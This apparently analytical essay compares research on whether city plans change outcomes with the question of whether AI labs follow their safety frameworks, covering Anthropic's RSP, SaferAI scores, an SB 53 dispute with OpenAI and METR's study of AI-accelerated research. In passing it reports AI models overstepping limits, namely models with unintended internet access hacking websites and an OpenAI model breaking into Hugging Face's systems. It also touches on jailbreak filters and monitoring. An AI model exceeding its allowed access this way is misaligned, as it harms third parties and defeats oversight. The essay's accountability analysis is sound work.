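The row for green building rules is the most promising, but only eight of the 39 cities that had such rules by the end of 2009 had adopted a climate plan first. Five passed the rules before adopting a plan, two did both in the same year, and the other 24 had no climate plan.

Residents' environmental preferences were a much better explanation. Corona, in southern California, ranked in about the lowest quarter of cities on both of Millard-Ball's measures of political and civic attitudes. His model predicts 4.9 certified green building projects there, but would predict 14.0 if Corona had Berkeley's attitudes. He concludes that climate plans mostly codify what cities would have done anyway, and he reached the same view in his case studies of individual Californian cities, published in 2013.

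Millard-Ball thinks the remaining errors in the models probably make the plans look more effective than they were. For example, a sceptical mayor might be converted by Al Gore's climate film and order both a plan and a programme of energy savings. The plan would then look effective even if nobody read it. For the errors to hide a real effect, something would have to make cities more likely to write plans but less likely to act, which he finds far-fetched.

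This is less far-fetched than he suggests, and a footnote in his paper gives a possible example. California's attorney general had taken legal action against cities such as Stockton over greenhouse gases, and some agreed to write a climate plan as part of the settlement. A city that writes a plan to end a lawsuit may well be less keen on climate action than others that look similar in the data. There were probably too few of these cities to change the result, but the same problem could arise wherever a law requires a plan.

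A bigger weakness is the timing. Climate planning in California grew quickly between 2007 and 2009, and his data on the eight measures end at various points between 2007 and early 2010, so most of the plans had a year or two at most to make a difference. The study is good evidence against large, quick effects, but it provides much less evidence about slow ones and no direct evidence about emissions.

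A newer study by Rachel Krause and colleagues, *Do municipal efforts ‘move the needle’ in reducing local greenhouse gas emissions?* (2025), does measure emissions. It tested two steps that experts often recommend to cities: completing an emissions inventory and employing dedicated sustainability staff. It used a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change in cities that took a step with the change over the same period in cities that didn't. According to the University of Kansas' *Study finds cities that conducted greenhouse gas emissions inventories moved needle*, cities with an inventory cut carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels significantly more than they otherwise would have.

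This qualifies Millard-Ball's result but doesn't overturn it. An inventory is a measurement, and a city can complete one without promising anything. Finding out where emissions come from may well help a city more than adopting a document about them. But Krause and colleagues assume that the two groups of cities would have followed parallel paths if neither had made an inventory. If cities tend to order an inventory just as they become serious about climate change, for example because the mayor has come to care about it, that new commitment alone could produce the effect. This is a more serious problem for their study than for Millard-Ball's.

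There is also some evidence that plans have less influence over time. Millard-Ball cites a 2020 study by Liao and colleagues in which sustainability plans seemed to motivate action when they were new and less so as they aged. *Assessing Land Use Plan Implementation* found a similar pattern in simulations of central Israel. The district plan had a pronounced effect on land values and densities at first, as people lowered their expectations of what they could build, but both later moved back towards the levels expected without a plan. Evaluators could therefore reach opposite conclusions about such a plan depending on whether they studied it in its second year or its fifteenth.

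### A plan that did make a difference

For his 2021 study, Millard-Ball looked for plans with arbitrary boundaries. One was San Francisco's Market and Octavia Plan, adopted in 2008. Planners had drawn its boundary largely a quarter of a mile from two light rail stations and from part of the route of a demolished freeway, so the buildings on either side were otherwise much alike. If new buildings just inside the boundary differ from those just outside, the plan is the likely reason. This method, called a regression discontinuity design, is closer to an experiment than anything else in this literature, because the city's politics, voters and housing market are the same on both sides of the boundary.

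Millard-Ball examined 607 planning applications across 10,573 plots of land. The plan had replaced a requirement of about one parking space per home with a maximum, as low as a quarter of a space in some places. It also removed limits on density and allowed taller buildings in parts of the area. He estimates that the plan cut parking by 0.39 spaces per home and raised the density of new projects by 96%. He found less evidence that it increased the number of sites redeveloped. The people he interviewed said housing in San Francisco was so expensive that developers would have built on most of the empty plots anyway.

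Two buildings a block apart on Market Street illustrate the difference. The one just outside the boundary has 18 homes and 18 parking spaces, while the one inside has 88 homes and 44 spaces. The developer of the project outside, the planning staff and the neighbourhood groups all wanted to apply at least some of the new rules to it, but that would have meant long delays, so it went ahead under the old ones.

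In Seattle, by contrast, Millard-Ball found little evidence that plans had affected development. The city had adopted plans in 2001 for the areas around eight future stations, and he studied 948 applications there. Between 2006 and 2016, average parking fell from 0.92 to 0.30 spaces per home inside the plan areas and from 0.85 to 0.51 outside them, with no statistically significant break at the boundary. Comparing only the two figures from inside the areas would have made the plans look successful. He did find one apparent effect, at Othello station, where the plan seemed to make redevelopment more likely. Planners told him that the plans had been adopted too long before the trains arrived to influence developers.

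He also interviewed 20 planners, activists, developers and architects to find out how the plans had worked. The plans worked partly because the new zoning rules allowed things that the old ones had forbidden. In Seattle the new rules also forbade some things, and a planner recalled turning down a Starbucks drive-through three times.

The other part concerns bargaining, and it is the best evidence in these studies on how people use a plan. In some of San Francisco's commercial districts, the new rules allowed half a parking space per home automatically and three quarters of a space with special permission. An early developer got the higher figure, but activists fought the request hard, and very few developers have asked for it since. The plan had given everyone a number to treat as reasonable. One activist described the plan as an effort to "fight some of those battles once". Residents in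 Seattle could not use their plans this way. They could comment on a building's design, but parking and height were legally closed to negotiation.

The San Francisco result warrants caution. Millard-Ball picked both cities because their plans seemed likely to have a measurable effect, so they are a poor guide to plans in general. He also discloses that he worked as a consultant on the early stages of the San Francisco plan and spoke at the hearings on its adoption. Parking had begun to fall before the city adopted the plan. He takes this as a sign that the planning process itself was changing what people regarded as normal, but a wider change in taste could have produced much the same pattern. On the other hand, planners later applied some of the new ideas in neighbouring areas, which would have narrowed the gap at the boundary and made the plan look less effective than it was.

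Studies of use elsewhere suggest that using a plan and adhering to it don't always go together. The researchers in central Israel found that high conformance did not necessarily mean the plan was performing well, much as in the Dutch study of urban containment. In Providence, by contrast, planners kept returning to plans that builders had mostly not carried out.

### Do better plans, or plans that people follow, bring better results?

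Almost no studies have tested whether following a plan more closely leads to better results. The closest evidence is on the quality of the plans themselves. Nelson and French (2002) studied the 1994 Northridge earthquake in Los Angeles and found less damage in places with better seismic safety plans. This is encouraging because it concerns actual damage, which these plans are meant to reduce. But it is only a correlation, and cities that plan carefully may also inspect their buildings more carefully, so the inspections may have prevented the damage.

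*According to the Plan* (Ramsey-Musolf, 2017), an analysis of housing plans in 43 Californian cities, observes that scholars had seldom checked whether better plans achieved their goals. For more than twenty years, they had instead graded the content of plans and treated a good grade as a proxy for effectiveness.

Planning authorities seldom check either. Scotland's authorities had reported on themselves every year under a Planning Performance Framework that began in 2011, and the Scottish Government later hired consultants to find out how it could measure results on the ground. The consultants' report, *Monitoring the outcomes of planning* (2018), calls the existing framework "overwhelmingly process-orientated" because it recorded such things as how fast officials decided applications. Wright (2018), in *monitoring the outcomes*, an article from the research team, counts only two measures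 related to outcomes, the number of homes completed and the take-up of land for employment. The reporting form had a heading for "key outcomes", but authorities listed their activities under it.

The consultants explain this well. An authority has a lot of control over its own work, less over which projects it approves, and less still over what anyone builds or whether the place improves. The things it controls most are also the easiest to count. But lack of data was a poor excuse for not monitoring outcomes, since the Scottish Government study found that authorities were already collecting all the data they needed and just hadn't put it in a database.

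The old measures also implicitly treated approving a project as a success. Several people told the consultants that this was wrong, because stopping bad development is part of a planning system's purpose. Measuring only what gets built leaves out refusals, which can be among the system's best decisions.

The study drew on meetings with people in the field, a half-day workshop and a review of documents. These sources are enough to establish what the Scottish framework contained, but the study did not survey how authorities elsewhere behave. Its findings do fit what Laurian and colleagues reported in 2010. The Royal Town Planning Institute's *Progressing performance* (2015) had also already warned that the value of planning in Scotland was not well measured and did not correspond to internal measures of performance.

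Scotland has since changed its system, though perhaps less than the consultants hoped. A 2019 act made annual performance reports compulsory. It also allowed ministers to set outcomes against which to assess authorities, as Orkney Islands Council's *National Planning Improvement Framework* explains. Under the replacement framework, authorities assess themselves and their peers review them. Aberdeenshire Council's *Planning performance* lists its five themes as people, culture, tools, engage and place, and only "place" obviously concerns what happens on the ground. According to the Scottish Government's *Planning performance high level group minutes* (2025), the pilot was still nearing completion in December 2025, more than seven years after the consultants reported.

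### What carries over to AI labs

The climate study suggests that comparing AI companies that have safety frameworks with those that don't could mislead, because the more cautious companies may also have been more willing to write one. More than 1,000 American cities had signed a mayors' agreement to strive for emission cuts, but Millard-Ball did not count this as setting a target, because signing required almost nothing of a city and mayors rarely backed it with any analysis of what was feasible. By the same rule, an AI company would get little credit for signing a pledge at a summit, and more for publishing a threshold along with the tests it will use.

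San Francisco's experience suggests that a plan changes decisions when somebody can hold the decision-maker to it. Activists there could read each application, cite the plan at a public hearing and threaten the developer with delay. In an AI company, a safety team, the board, an external assessor or a regulator might play that role. They would need to hear about a decision before it was final and be able to impose consequences if the company ignored them. Otherwise they would be more like the residents of Seattle, who could read the plans but do little with them.

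The Israeli studies raise the question of which version of a framework to use as the standard. Using the first version makes every later revision look like a violation, while using the current one hides any weakening of the rules. It makes sense to check each decision against the version in force at the time, and to judge separately whether each revision was an improvement.

City plans differ from AI safety frameworks in several ways, first in whom they bind. An AI company writes rules for itself and has no developers or landowners to persuade, so adherence should be easier than it is for a city, and a clean record is less impressive. The company can also drop an inconvenient requirement rather than breach it. City councils can amend their plans too, but developers and residents with a stake in the old version will often object. California's SB 53, which makes the framework legally binding,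 narrows this difference.

Secrecy is a bigger obstacle for researchers. Nearly all the studies of cities depended on records that researchers could get without the planners' help, including permit files, tax databases, the census and aerial images. Brody and Highfield, for example, could see where a county had lost wetlands without the county's cooperation. But when an AI company cuts short a test or overrules its safety team, outsiders mostly learn of it from the company, its employees or an assessor the company has let in. Each of these sources sees only some of the decisions and may have reasons to leave things out.

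AI companies also change too quickly for these methods. Millard-Ball had about eight years of planning applications after San Francisco adopted its plan, long enough to see an effect. Anthropic went from version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy to version 3.4 in under five months, and its models changed during that time too. Even with full access, a researcher would have few decisions to study under any one version. There are also few companies to compare. Millard-Ball had 478 cities and still got fragile results on several measures, whereas METR counted twelve published frameworks. Statistical designs like his are therefore mostly impractical, and evaluators will have to rely on close study of individual decisions, which is closer to what Faludi's team did in Leiden.

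The most important difference between city plans and AI safety frameworks is the kind of harm they address. A city that allows too much parking can correct the mistake in the next hundred buildings, and a researcher can average over all of them. Even earthquakes and hurricanes happen often enough for one city to learn from damage in another. AI safety frameworks mainly address events that have not happened yet and may be irreversible, so a company can't wait for the kind of evidence Nelson and French had. Averages are also much less useful for judging these frameworks. Planners would be pleased if 95% of new buildings followed a city's parking rules, but an AI company that protected its most dangerous model on 95% of days could still have it stolen on one of the others. An evaluator would have to find out what happened on those days.

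## Can anyone tell whether a lab has followed its framework?

Anyone can check some of the promises in a safety framework by comparing dates. In version 3.4 of its RSP, Anthropic promises that each Risk Report will describe its models as of a date no more than 30 days before publication. It published the August edition of its *Risk Report* (2026) on August 14, with a coverage date of July 15, exactly 30 days earlier.

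Checking other promises requires inside access. For example, Anthropic says it will keep its filters against chemical and biological weapons at least as robust as the first version it deployed. To confirm that, someone would have to try to get past both versions. A few promises are too vague for anyone to show a breach. Anthropic also says it "would strongly consider pausing" development or deployment to make its models safer, but no outsider could prove that its managers hadn't strongly considered it.

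### Are the promises precise enough to check?

The most detailed answer comes from SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It gives a reason for each of the 780 scores.

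Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere lowest, with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that matched the highest score among the twelve on every criterion would score 51%. The table breaks these results down by the study's four dimensions.

| Dimension | What it covers | Median score | Copying the best peer on everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | Finding known and unknown dangers | 16% | 47% |
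| Risk analysis and evaluation | Deciding how much risk is acceptable and setting thresholds | 17% | 28% |
| Risk treatment | Safeguards, and checks that they work | 21% | 54% |
| Risk governance | Who decides, who challenges and who audits | 20% | 75% |

The gap is widest in governance, probably because companies can borrow ready-made practices from other industries. Few had done so. Only Anthropic documented anything like a dedicated executive risk officer, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero for internal audit.

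The analysis and evaluation dimension matters most for checking adherence, and even the best practices score badly on it. Stelling and colleagues wanted each company to state the most risk it would accept, as a probability and severity of harm, and then set pairs of measurable thresholds, one for the danger and one for the safeguard. For example, a hypothetical company might promise that if a model can correctly answer half of a set of questions about growing a pathogen, its filters must stop 99% of expert attempts to get those answers. An auditor could check both numbers. But all twelve companies scored below 25% on defining acceptable risk, and they often used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure them.

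Most companies also scored near zero on looking for dangers they had not already listed. On loss of control, where AI systems escape human direction, they mostly described research they hoped to do rather than safeguards they would apply. The frameworks also used phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" when describing some of the biggest decisions, including whether to pause development. Stelling and colleagues suggest that the frameworks may work better for helping a company improve than for holding it to account.

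The researchers scored documents by whether they contained a commitment, and acknowledge that they did not assess its quality or whether the company kept it. A company with a low score may do far more than it has promised. The benchmark is also demanding, since aviation and nuclear power had decades to develop their practices. The scores date from before Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. Nobody has shown that companies with better-written frameworks are safer, and the grades that scholars gave to Californian housing plans have the same weakness.

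Alaga and colleagues at GovAI, a research organisation, proposed grading before SaferAI did. Their 2024 rubric has seven criteria, each graded from A to F, but they did not apply it to any company. Stelling and colleagues thought that broad criteria such as "robustness" did not specify which practices would satisfy them, so they wrote narrower ones.

Precision has drawbacks, though. Anthropic's first RSP was in some ways easier to check than the current one. It specified, for example, that evaluators should use 1% of computing power to draw out a model's abilities. Anthropic replaced such details with more general requirements in October 2024 because, according to the policy's changelog, specific methods can go out of date as research advances. The company found lists of controls "overly rigid" and now prefers to ask what argument a developer should be able to make for a model's safety.

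This may well lead to better decisions, because a team could spend its 1% badly and still comply. But an auditor then has to judge an argument instead of counting something, and Anthropic concedes that companies may have very different views of what makes a good risk assessment.

### What companies have admitted

Most of what outsiders know about departures from frameworks comes from the companies themselves. Anthropic's August Risk Report disclosed that filters that are supposed to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon did not run on contractors' conversations from May 2025, when it first deployed models with these safeguards, until April 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* treats this as the report's most serious disclosure.

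It is hard to say whether this was a breach. Anthropic had said its models needed protection that included these filters, but since October 2024 its policy had allowed access controls and monitoring to replace the full safeguards for internal use and for sufficiently trusted users. An auditor would have to find out whether Anthropic had decided to trust these contractors, how it limited their access and whether anyone was monitoring them. Anthropic may have complied if it had made that decision and had the other controls in place. But it would be hard to call it compliance if Anthropic had failed to notice that the filters were off, even if every contractor was harmless.

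The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz goes through the same report in detail in *Anthropic Risk Report* and lists other disclosures, including a case in which AI agents with access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring or restrictions. He also recalls a set of tests in which Anthropic's models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic discovered this only when it reviewed its records after the incidents at OpenAI.

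Mowshowitz nevertheless thought slightly better of Anthropic afterwards. He had expected mistakes at least as bad, and had not expected the company to disclose them all. His reaction is sensible, because a company that never searches its records will have no lapses to report. Ranking companies by the number of lapses they admit would therefore penalise the companies that check their records.

Anthropic's policy commits the company to keep its practices in line with what its Risk Reports describe, or else to track and report noteworthy deviations. Anthropic can therefore let a safeguard lapse and still be fully compliant if it later reports the lapse. That gives staff a reason to be candid, but it also means that compliance alone doesn't show whether the safeguards stayed in place.

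Outsiders also cannot assume they would hear about a serious breach. Anthropic's staff can report suspected violations anonymously, and the company promises to investigate and to update its board every quarter. If it confirms a violation that involves a material safety risk, it must tell the board promptly, but it can decide whether to tell the public.

### The accusation against OpenAI

In September 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, accused OpenAI of breaking California's SB 53 at least three times that year. The dispute is about the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI published in May (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). In it, OpenAI says it will assess each new model in four areas of risk and assign it a tier from one to three in each area, with different safeguards for each tier.

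OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September, without publishing a tier for any of them. It did publish assessments under its older Preparedness Framework, under which it designated Astra as Critical for cybersecurity. But according to the Midas Project, that framework has no assessment for loss of control, which is one of the four areas in the newer document. The omission matters because an OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face's systems that summer.

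OpenAI told Fortune that it was "confident" it complied with the law. It described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach, and the Frontier Governance Framework as an explanation of how its practices align with regulatory requirements. Tyler Johnston, founder of the nonprofit The Midas Project, argues that the law lets a company choose its own rules and only requires it to follow them. As of mid-September, no court had ruled on the nonprofit's accusation. Each violation can cost a company up to $1 million, but Stelling and colleagues note that it remains legally unclear what counts as one.

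The two sides disagree mainly about what OpenAI had promised. Anyone can see that the tiers are missing from the documents OpenAI published with its models, but if it promised only to assign tiers, it may have done so privately. The missing tiers also may not be a violation if the Preparedness Framework is the framework that the law makes binding.

Based on Fortune's account, the Midas Project seems to have the stronger case, because a company that publishes a document to satisfy a law can't easily dismiss the promises in it as commentary. But a missing assessment is about the simplest thing an outsider could look for, and even this has led to a dispute over which document counts.

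### A harder case: has AI doubled the pace of AI research?

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is harder to check because it depends on a measurement that few people can make. AI can meet the threshold either by replacing the company's researchers, which Anthropic takes to mean at a cost within a factor of five, or by dramatically accelerating AI progress.

Replacement is the simpler possibility to rule out. Mowshowitz describes an internal test that measures how often a model finds the root cause of problems that Anthropic's staff had already solved. An unreleased model, called Model 2, scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. Anthropic thinks a model that could replace its research staff would score about 85%.

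The definition of dramatic acceleration has three parts. Anthropic must observe or expect AI capabilities as a whole to improve twice as fast as they would have without much help from AI. The pace must also be twice the fastest that Anthropic had previously sustained over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, in a way that seems likely to speed up progress even more.

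Doubling the pace of progress requires much more than doubling researchers' output. In the policy's example, a doubled pace means an 81-fold gain in a year instead of a ninefold one. If computing power still grows threefold, as in a normal year, algorithms have to improve 27-fold (81 ÷ 3). At their normal rate of threefold a year, that would take three years.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a similar calculation to estimate how much faster researchers would have to work. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas as well as time to think of them. If labour and experiments matter equally, and only labour speeds up, algorithmic progress rises with the square root of the speedup, so tripling progress would take a ninefold speedup in labour. Cotra thinks the figure is now nearer ten, because researchers use up the easier ideas sooner and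 the next ones take more work. So a lab whose researchers had become three times as productive could truthfully say that it was well short of the threshold.

#### What Anthropic told the public in August

By the summer, Anthropic's most capable models were doing much of its engineering. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that went into Anthropic's products and systems. Anthropic acknowledged in the public version of its August Risk Report that AI had sped up its research considerably, but estimated the speedup at less than twofold.

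The private version, which METR read, was less definite. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that the pace had risen 1.97-fold on one of Anthropic's leading indicators. METR thought a public figure of roughly two would have been more informative than one of less than two.

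METR's criticism is fair. The public statement matched Anthropic's best guess, so it was not false, but with an estimate of 1.97 against a threshold of 2.0, the uncertainty was the most important thing to report. The policy also covers a doubling that Anthropic expects but has not yet observed. If the company believed in July that the pace was still rising, it arguably had reason to declare the threshold met then.

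#### What METR found

METR published its review of the Risk Report on November 5, alongside a longer study of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small team spent 11 weeks on the study, interviewing about 15 employees and examining employee surveys and data on computing power, staffing and the performance of released and unreleased models.

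Most of the team concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Their main published evidence was a composite score from many benchmarks, which had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Brinsa gives a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, but this covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions about how hard the tasks are give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. Lorica adds that the estimate falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models.

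METR tentatively estimated that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the speedup by October 2026, although other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. It was more confident in ruling out faster growth in training compute as a cause. It gave little weight to informal polls in which Anthropic's staff said, on average, that the best internal model made them 12 times faster at their own work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers can't re-derive the conclusion themselves.

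They couldn't have reached it by testing released models either. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that someone who looked only at public models could argue that ability jumped once, with no lasting change in the pace of progress. He thinks that argument fails once the unreleased models are included.

#### Had Anthropic already crossed the line?

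METR considered it plausible that the models of mid-July had crossed the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the study and did not see the redacted material, went further on November 6 and wrote that it looked as though the threshold had already been crossed. She argued that the study met the definition's two main requirements, because it found roughly a doubling and attributed most of the continuing acceleration to AI.

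This argument has gaps. Anthropic's definition compares progress with the fastest pace it had previously sustained, whereas METR used the pace over a particular period, which included a relatively slow stretch before late 2025. That could make the later increase look bigger. The definition also covers capabilities as a whole, while METR's evidence is strongest for tasks with clear answers. But Anthropic only has to expect a doubling, and automation only has to be a plausible cause of much of it. Those standards are low, so although the case for July is weaker, Cotra was probably right about November. Four days later, Anthropic agreed that it had met the threshold.

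| Date in 2026 | Source | Position on the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| July 8 | Anthropic's policy, version 3.4 | Revised definition takes effect |
| August 14 | Anthropic's public Risk Report | Research is faster, but not yet by a factor of two |
| Early November | Anthropic's share-offering prospectus | The company "may imminently meet" it |
| November 5 | METR | The mid-July models had plausibly crossed it |
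| November 6 | Cotra | It looks already crossed |
| November 9 | Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.2 | This model has not met it, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
| November 10 | Anthropic's amended prospectus | The company has met it |

Zinner points out that Anthropic's statements of November 9 and 10 can both be true, since the first is only about Mythos 5.2 and the second is based on the progress Anthropic expects from future models. The same reasoning makes it hard to fault the August report. Under the policy, the threshold is met if "we determine" that it is, so on a strict reading Anthropic crossed it on November 10, when its managers made the decision. An auditor who checks procedure would find the company compliant in both August and November, even if METR is right about July.

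To find a breach, the auditor would have to show that nobody could reasonably have put the figure below two on the evidence Anthropic had in August. That is close to impossible when estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, wrote after METR's study that many of its conclusions matched his own, but that it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the company's research. He is one of the two people with the final say on whether Anthropic's risk assessments are adequate, and companies have reasons to avoid declaring that they have crossed a threshold.

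METR could suspect Anthropic of having crossed a danger threshold and still call the catastrophic risk low. In a Risk Report passage quoted by Mowshowitz, Anthropic explains that a doubled pace is a "potential early warning". The danger it has in mind is a runaway process in which AI research feeds on itself and produces an effective gain of between a thousand and ten billion times in a year. In the policy's example, a doubled pace would produce a gain of only 81 times.

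### What crossing the threshold requires

Crossing the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop. In the Risk Report, the company listed four measures that it planned to complete by the time its models got there:

- ambitious research projects on protecting its systems from the world's best-resourced attackers
- "eyes on everything", meaning logs of all critical AI development, with AI searching them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or models
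- systematic assessments of its models' alignment, including attempts to fool its own auditing methods
- internal red-teaming, in which the company attacks its own safeguards, that finds more weaknesses than the outsiders it pays through bug bounties

Under the policy, Anthropic will also publish a Risk Report on the state of all this, and at least one disinterested outside expert will review it.

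Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company met its red-teaming goal on October 6, almost three months early. Anthropic built an automated system and compared the results with bug bounties it had run against its biological weapons filters between April and September. This is one of the more checkable promises in the policy, but its wording still differs between documents. The RSP calls for internal testing that performs better than the bounty hunters, while the Roadmap goal was to match or exceed them, so a tie would satisfy only the Roadmap.

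Mowshowitz judged in August that Anthropic was not close to completing all four measures. If some were still unfinished on November 10, the company could argue that it had not broken a commitment, because the policy's list only summarises commitments made elsewhere, according to a footnote, and the Roadmap's goals are explicitly "not hard commitments". An auditor might have to record a missed goal but no violation, even though Anthropic had announced that it had reached the point the measures were meant for.

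The policy requires Anthropic to delay development in only two situations, both of which depend on its rivals. In the first, Anthropic has built or will soon build a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor is about to do the same. It must then delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make such an argument. It must then match their precautions. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to know whether either situation applies.

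Anthropic's definition of "highly capable" also makes it unclear whether the company must now get an outside review. It defines a highly capable model as one that it concludes has crossed the threshold for automated research. An outside review is compulsory when a Risk Report covers such a model and has significant redactions. But Anthropic based its November decision on the models it expects to build, and had said the day before that its newest model had not met the threshold. Read literally, the definition means that Anthropic has crossed the threshold without yet having a model that triggers this rule. The more natural reading is that the outside review promised in the list of measures now applies. The next Risk Report is due by mid-February 2027, six months after the last one, and should make clear which reading the company has adopted.

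### What "compliant" is worth

If the outside firm that Anthropic hires each year reported that the company had followed its policy, that would mean Anthropic published its reports on time, the right people approved them and staff had a channel for complaints. This would be useful to know because a company that neglected these things would deserve less trust on everything else, and because researchers can't judge whether a safeguard worked until someone confirms that it was in use.

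Passing a procedural audit wouldn't mean that the company's reasoning was good. Anthropic kept its promise to publish a Risk Report in February 2026, in which it argued that the risk from automated research was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* agreed with that conclusion but found that the report did not adequately support it. A procedural audit would still count the report as a success, because Anthropic published it as promised.

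It would also be unfair to compare companies by how many promises they kept. The Midas Project could make its accusation against OpenAI because OpenAI had published four areas of risk and three tiers. If OpenAI had instead written that it "may consider loss of control as appropriate", the Midas Project would have had nothing to accuse it of. Comparing compliance rates therefore favors companies that write vague promises, unless the auditor also reports how precise the promises were. SaferAI's scores are best used for this.

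Auditors could partly solve this by giving a result for each promise instead of a single verdict. Durham's housing policy suggested the labels "kept", "broken" and "untested", and AI frameworks also need "uncheckable". On the public evidence, Anthropic has kept its 30-day rule, but its promise to strongly consider a pause is uncheckable. So is its August judgement that AI had not yet doubled the pace of research, at least for anyone outside the company who hasn't seen what METR saw.

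## Do frameworks change what labs decide?

If a company promises only what it already planned to do, an auditor would find that it kept every promise, even though the framework changed nothing. To find out whether a framework matters, an evaluator has to ask whether decision-makers used it, which is the performance test from city planning. AI companies make most of these decisions in private, so the public evidence is mainly one insider's detailed account, the companies' own announcements, and the dates of their actions.

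### What would count as evidence

An evaluator who could see inside a company would look for four signs that a framework had informed a decision:

- The people deciding knew what the framework required of them.
- They cited it before the decision was final, for example in minutes or in a recommendation to the board.
- They weighed it against something else they wanted, such as an earlier release.
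- If they departed from it, they gave reasons that dealt with the purpose of the requirement.

Citation is the easiest of these to fake, because a company can add a reference to its framework when it writes the press release. Weighing the framework in a decision is harder to fake, because it usually leaves evidence, such as a delay, an expense or an argument that somebody lost.

A decision can show all of these signs even if the company would have made it without the framework. Managers may, for example, decide to hold a model back and only then notice that the framework supports the same decision. To show that the framework changed a decision, an evaluator needs some evidence that the company would otherwise have acted differently. This could be that someone argued for another course and gave way because of the framework, or that a new restriction began on the day a model met the framework's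 condition, when nothing else had changed.

A lab looks responsible when it credits a cautious decision to its framework, so such claims deserve some suspicion. A lab that says its framework was not the reason gives up that credit, so it is probably telling the truth.

### What the policy changed inside Anthropic

The insider, Holden Karnofsky, worked with METR in 2023 on the original idea of responsible scaling policies. He joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work mainly on its policy, and led the writing of version 3. He published his account on February 24, 2026, the day version 3 came out, and presented it as his own view rather than the company's.

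Karnofsky had hoped that frameworks would create urgency. A company that has publicly said a model with certain abilities needs certain safeguards would be embarrassed to reach those abilities without them, so its staff would work harder to get the safeguards ready. He thinks this worked best for preventing jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's refusals. Anthropic's policy called for a package of safeguards known as ASL-3 on models that might help novices make chemical or biological weapons, and those models had to be hard to jailbreak on these subjects. Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have made them as robust without something very like the policy. The policy was largely why Anthropic's researchers gave priority to the filters that block such requests.

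Anthropic had to deploy the filters as well as invent them. Engineers had to build them into the systems that serve customers and keep running costs down. Other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests the filters had blocked, decide who deserved an exemption, and get the partners that offer Claude on their own platforms to run the same filters. These people had different managers, priorities and opinions about what was dangerous. Pressman and Wildavsky found much the same problem in Oakland. Everyone at Anthropic knew that the company had publicly declared the goal and that its leaders supported it. The Responsible Scaling Officer took part in many of the decisions and met regularly with the departments involved.

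Karnofsky's account is the best public evidence that a framework has changed decisions at an AI company. According to him, people knew the requirement, referred to it, and put it ahead of work they would have preferred to do. He is unsure whether the result justified the effort. The policy also did not get the filters running everywhere. The Next Web reported that they failed to run on contractors' conversations for eleven months, until April 2026, so the problem had not been fixed when Karnofsky wrote his account.

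Karnofsky calls the policy's effect on security mixed. It led Anthropic to build up its security capacity, which he thinks was good. But the company also concentrated on preventing theft of its models' weights, especially by limiting how much data could leave its systems, which makes it harder to copy out a file as large as a model. He considers the limits a reasonable bet but worries that they took attention away from many small, dull improvements that would have protected Anthropic against a wider range of threats.

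Staff also disagreed about what the security standard meant. Some thought it required that even a technically sophisticated employee with authorised access be unable to steal the weights, which Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time available. Others had a lower standard in mind, which he thinks Anthropic probably met without the data limits. So the policy clearly influenced the company's security work, but some of that influence may have been unhelpful.

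Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a company-wide security drive that began in early April and took precedence over other work, including research where necessary. The company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. It also reduced the number of accounts with standing access to sensitive systems, blocked outgoing traffic by default and retired old configurations. This fits Karnofsky's criticism, since much of it is the unglamorous work he thought the old policy had crowded out. The new Frontier Safety Roadmap covers work of this kind and may have helped, but Anthropic says it acted because its latest model had become a target for well-resourced attackers and its use of autonomous agents had outgrown its controls.

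#### Why a written report made safeguards harder to weaken

Anthropic activated the ASL-3 protections in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. It then wrote a report for its board and the public explaining why it believed the protections met the standard. Karnofsky, who worked on the report, found that collecting information from many teams showed Anthropic its biggest weaknesses and which parts of its argument mattered most.

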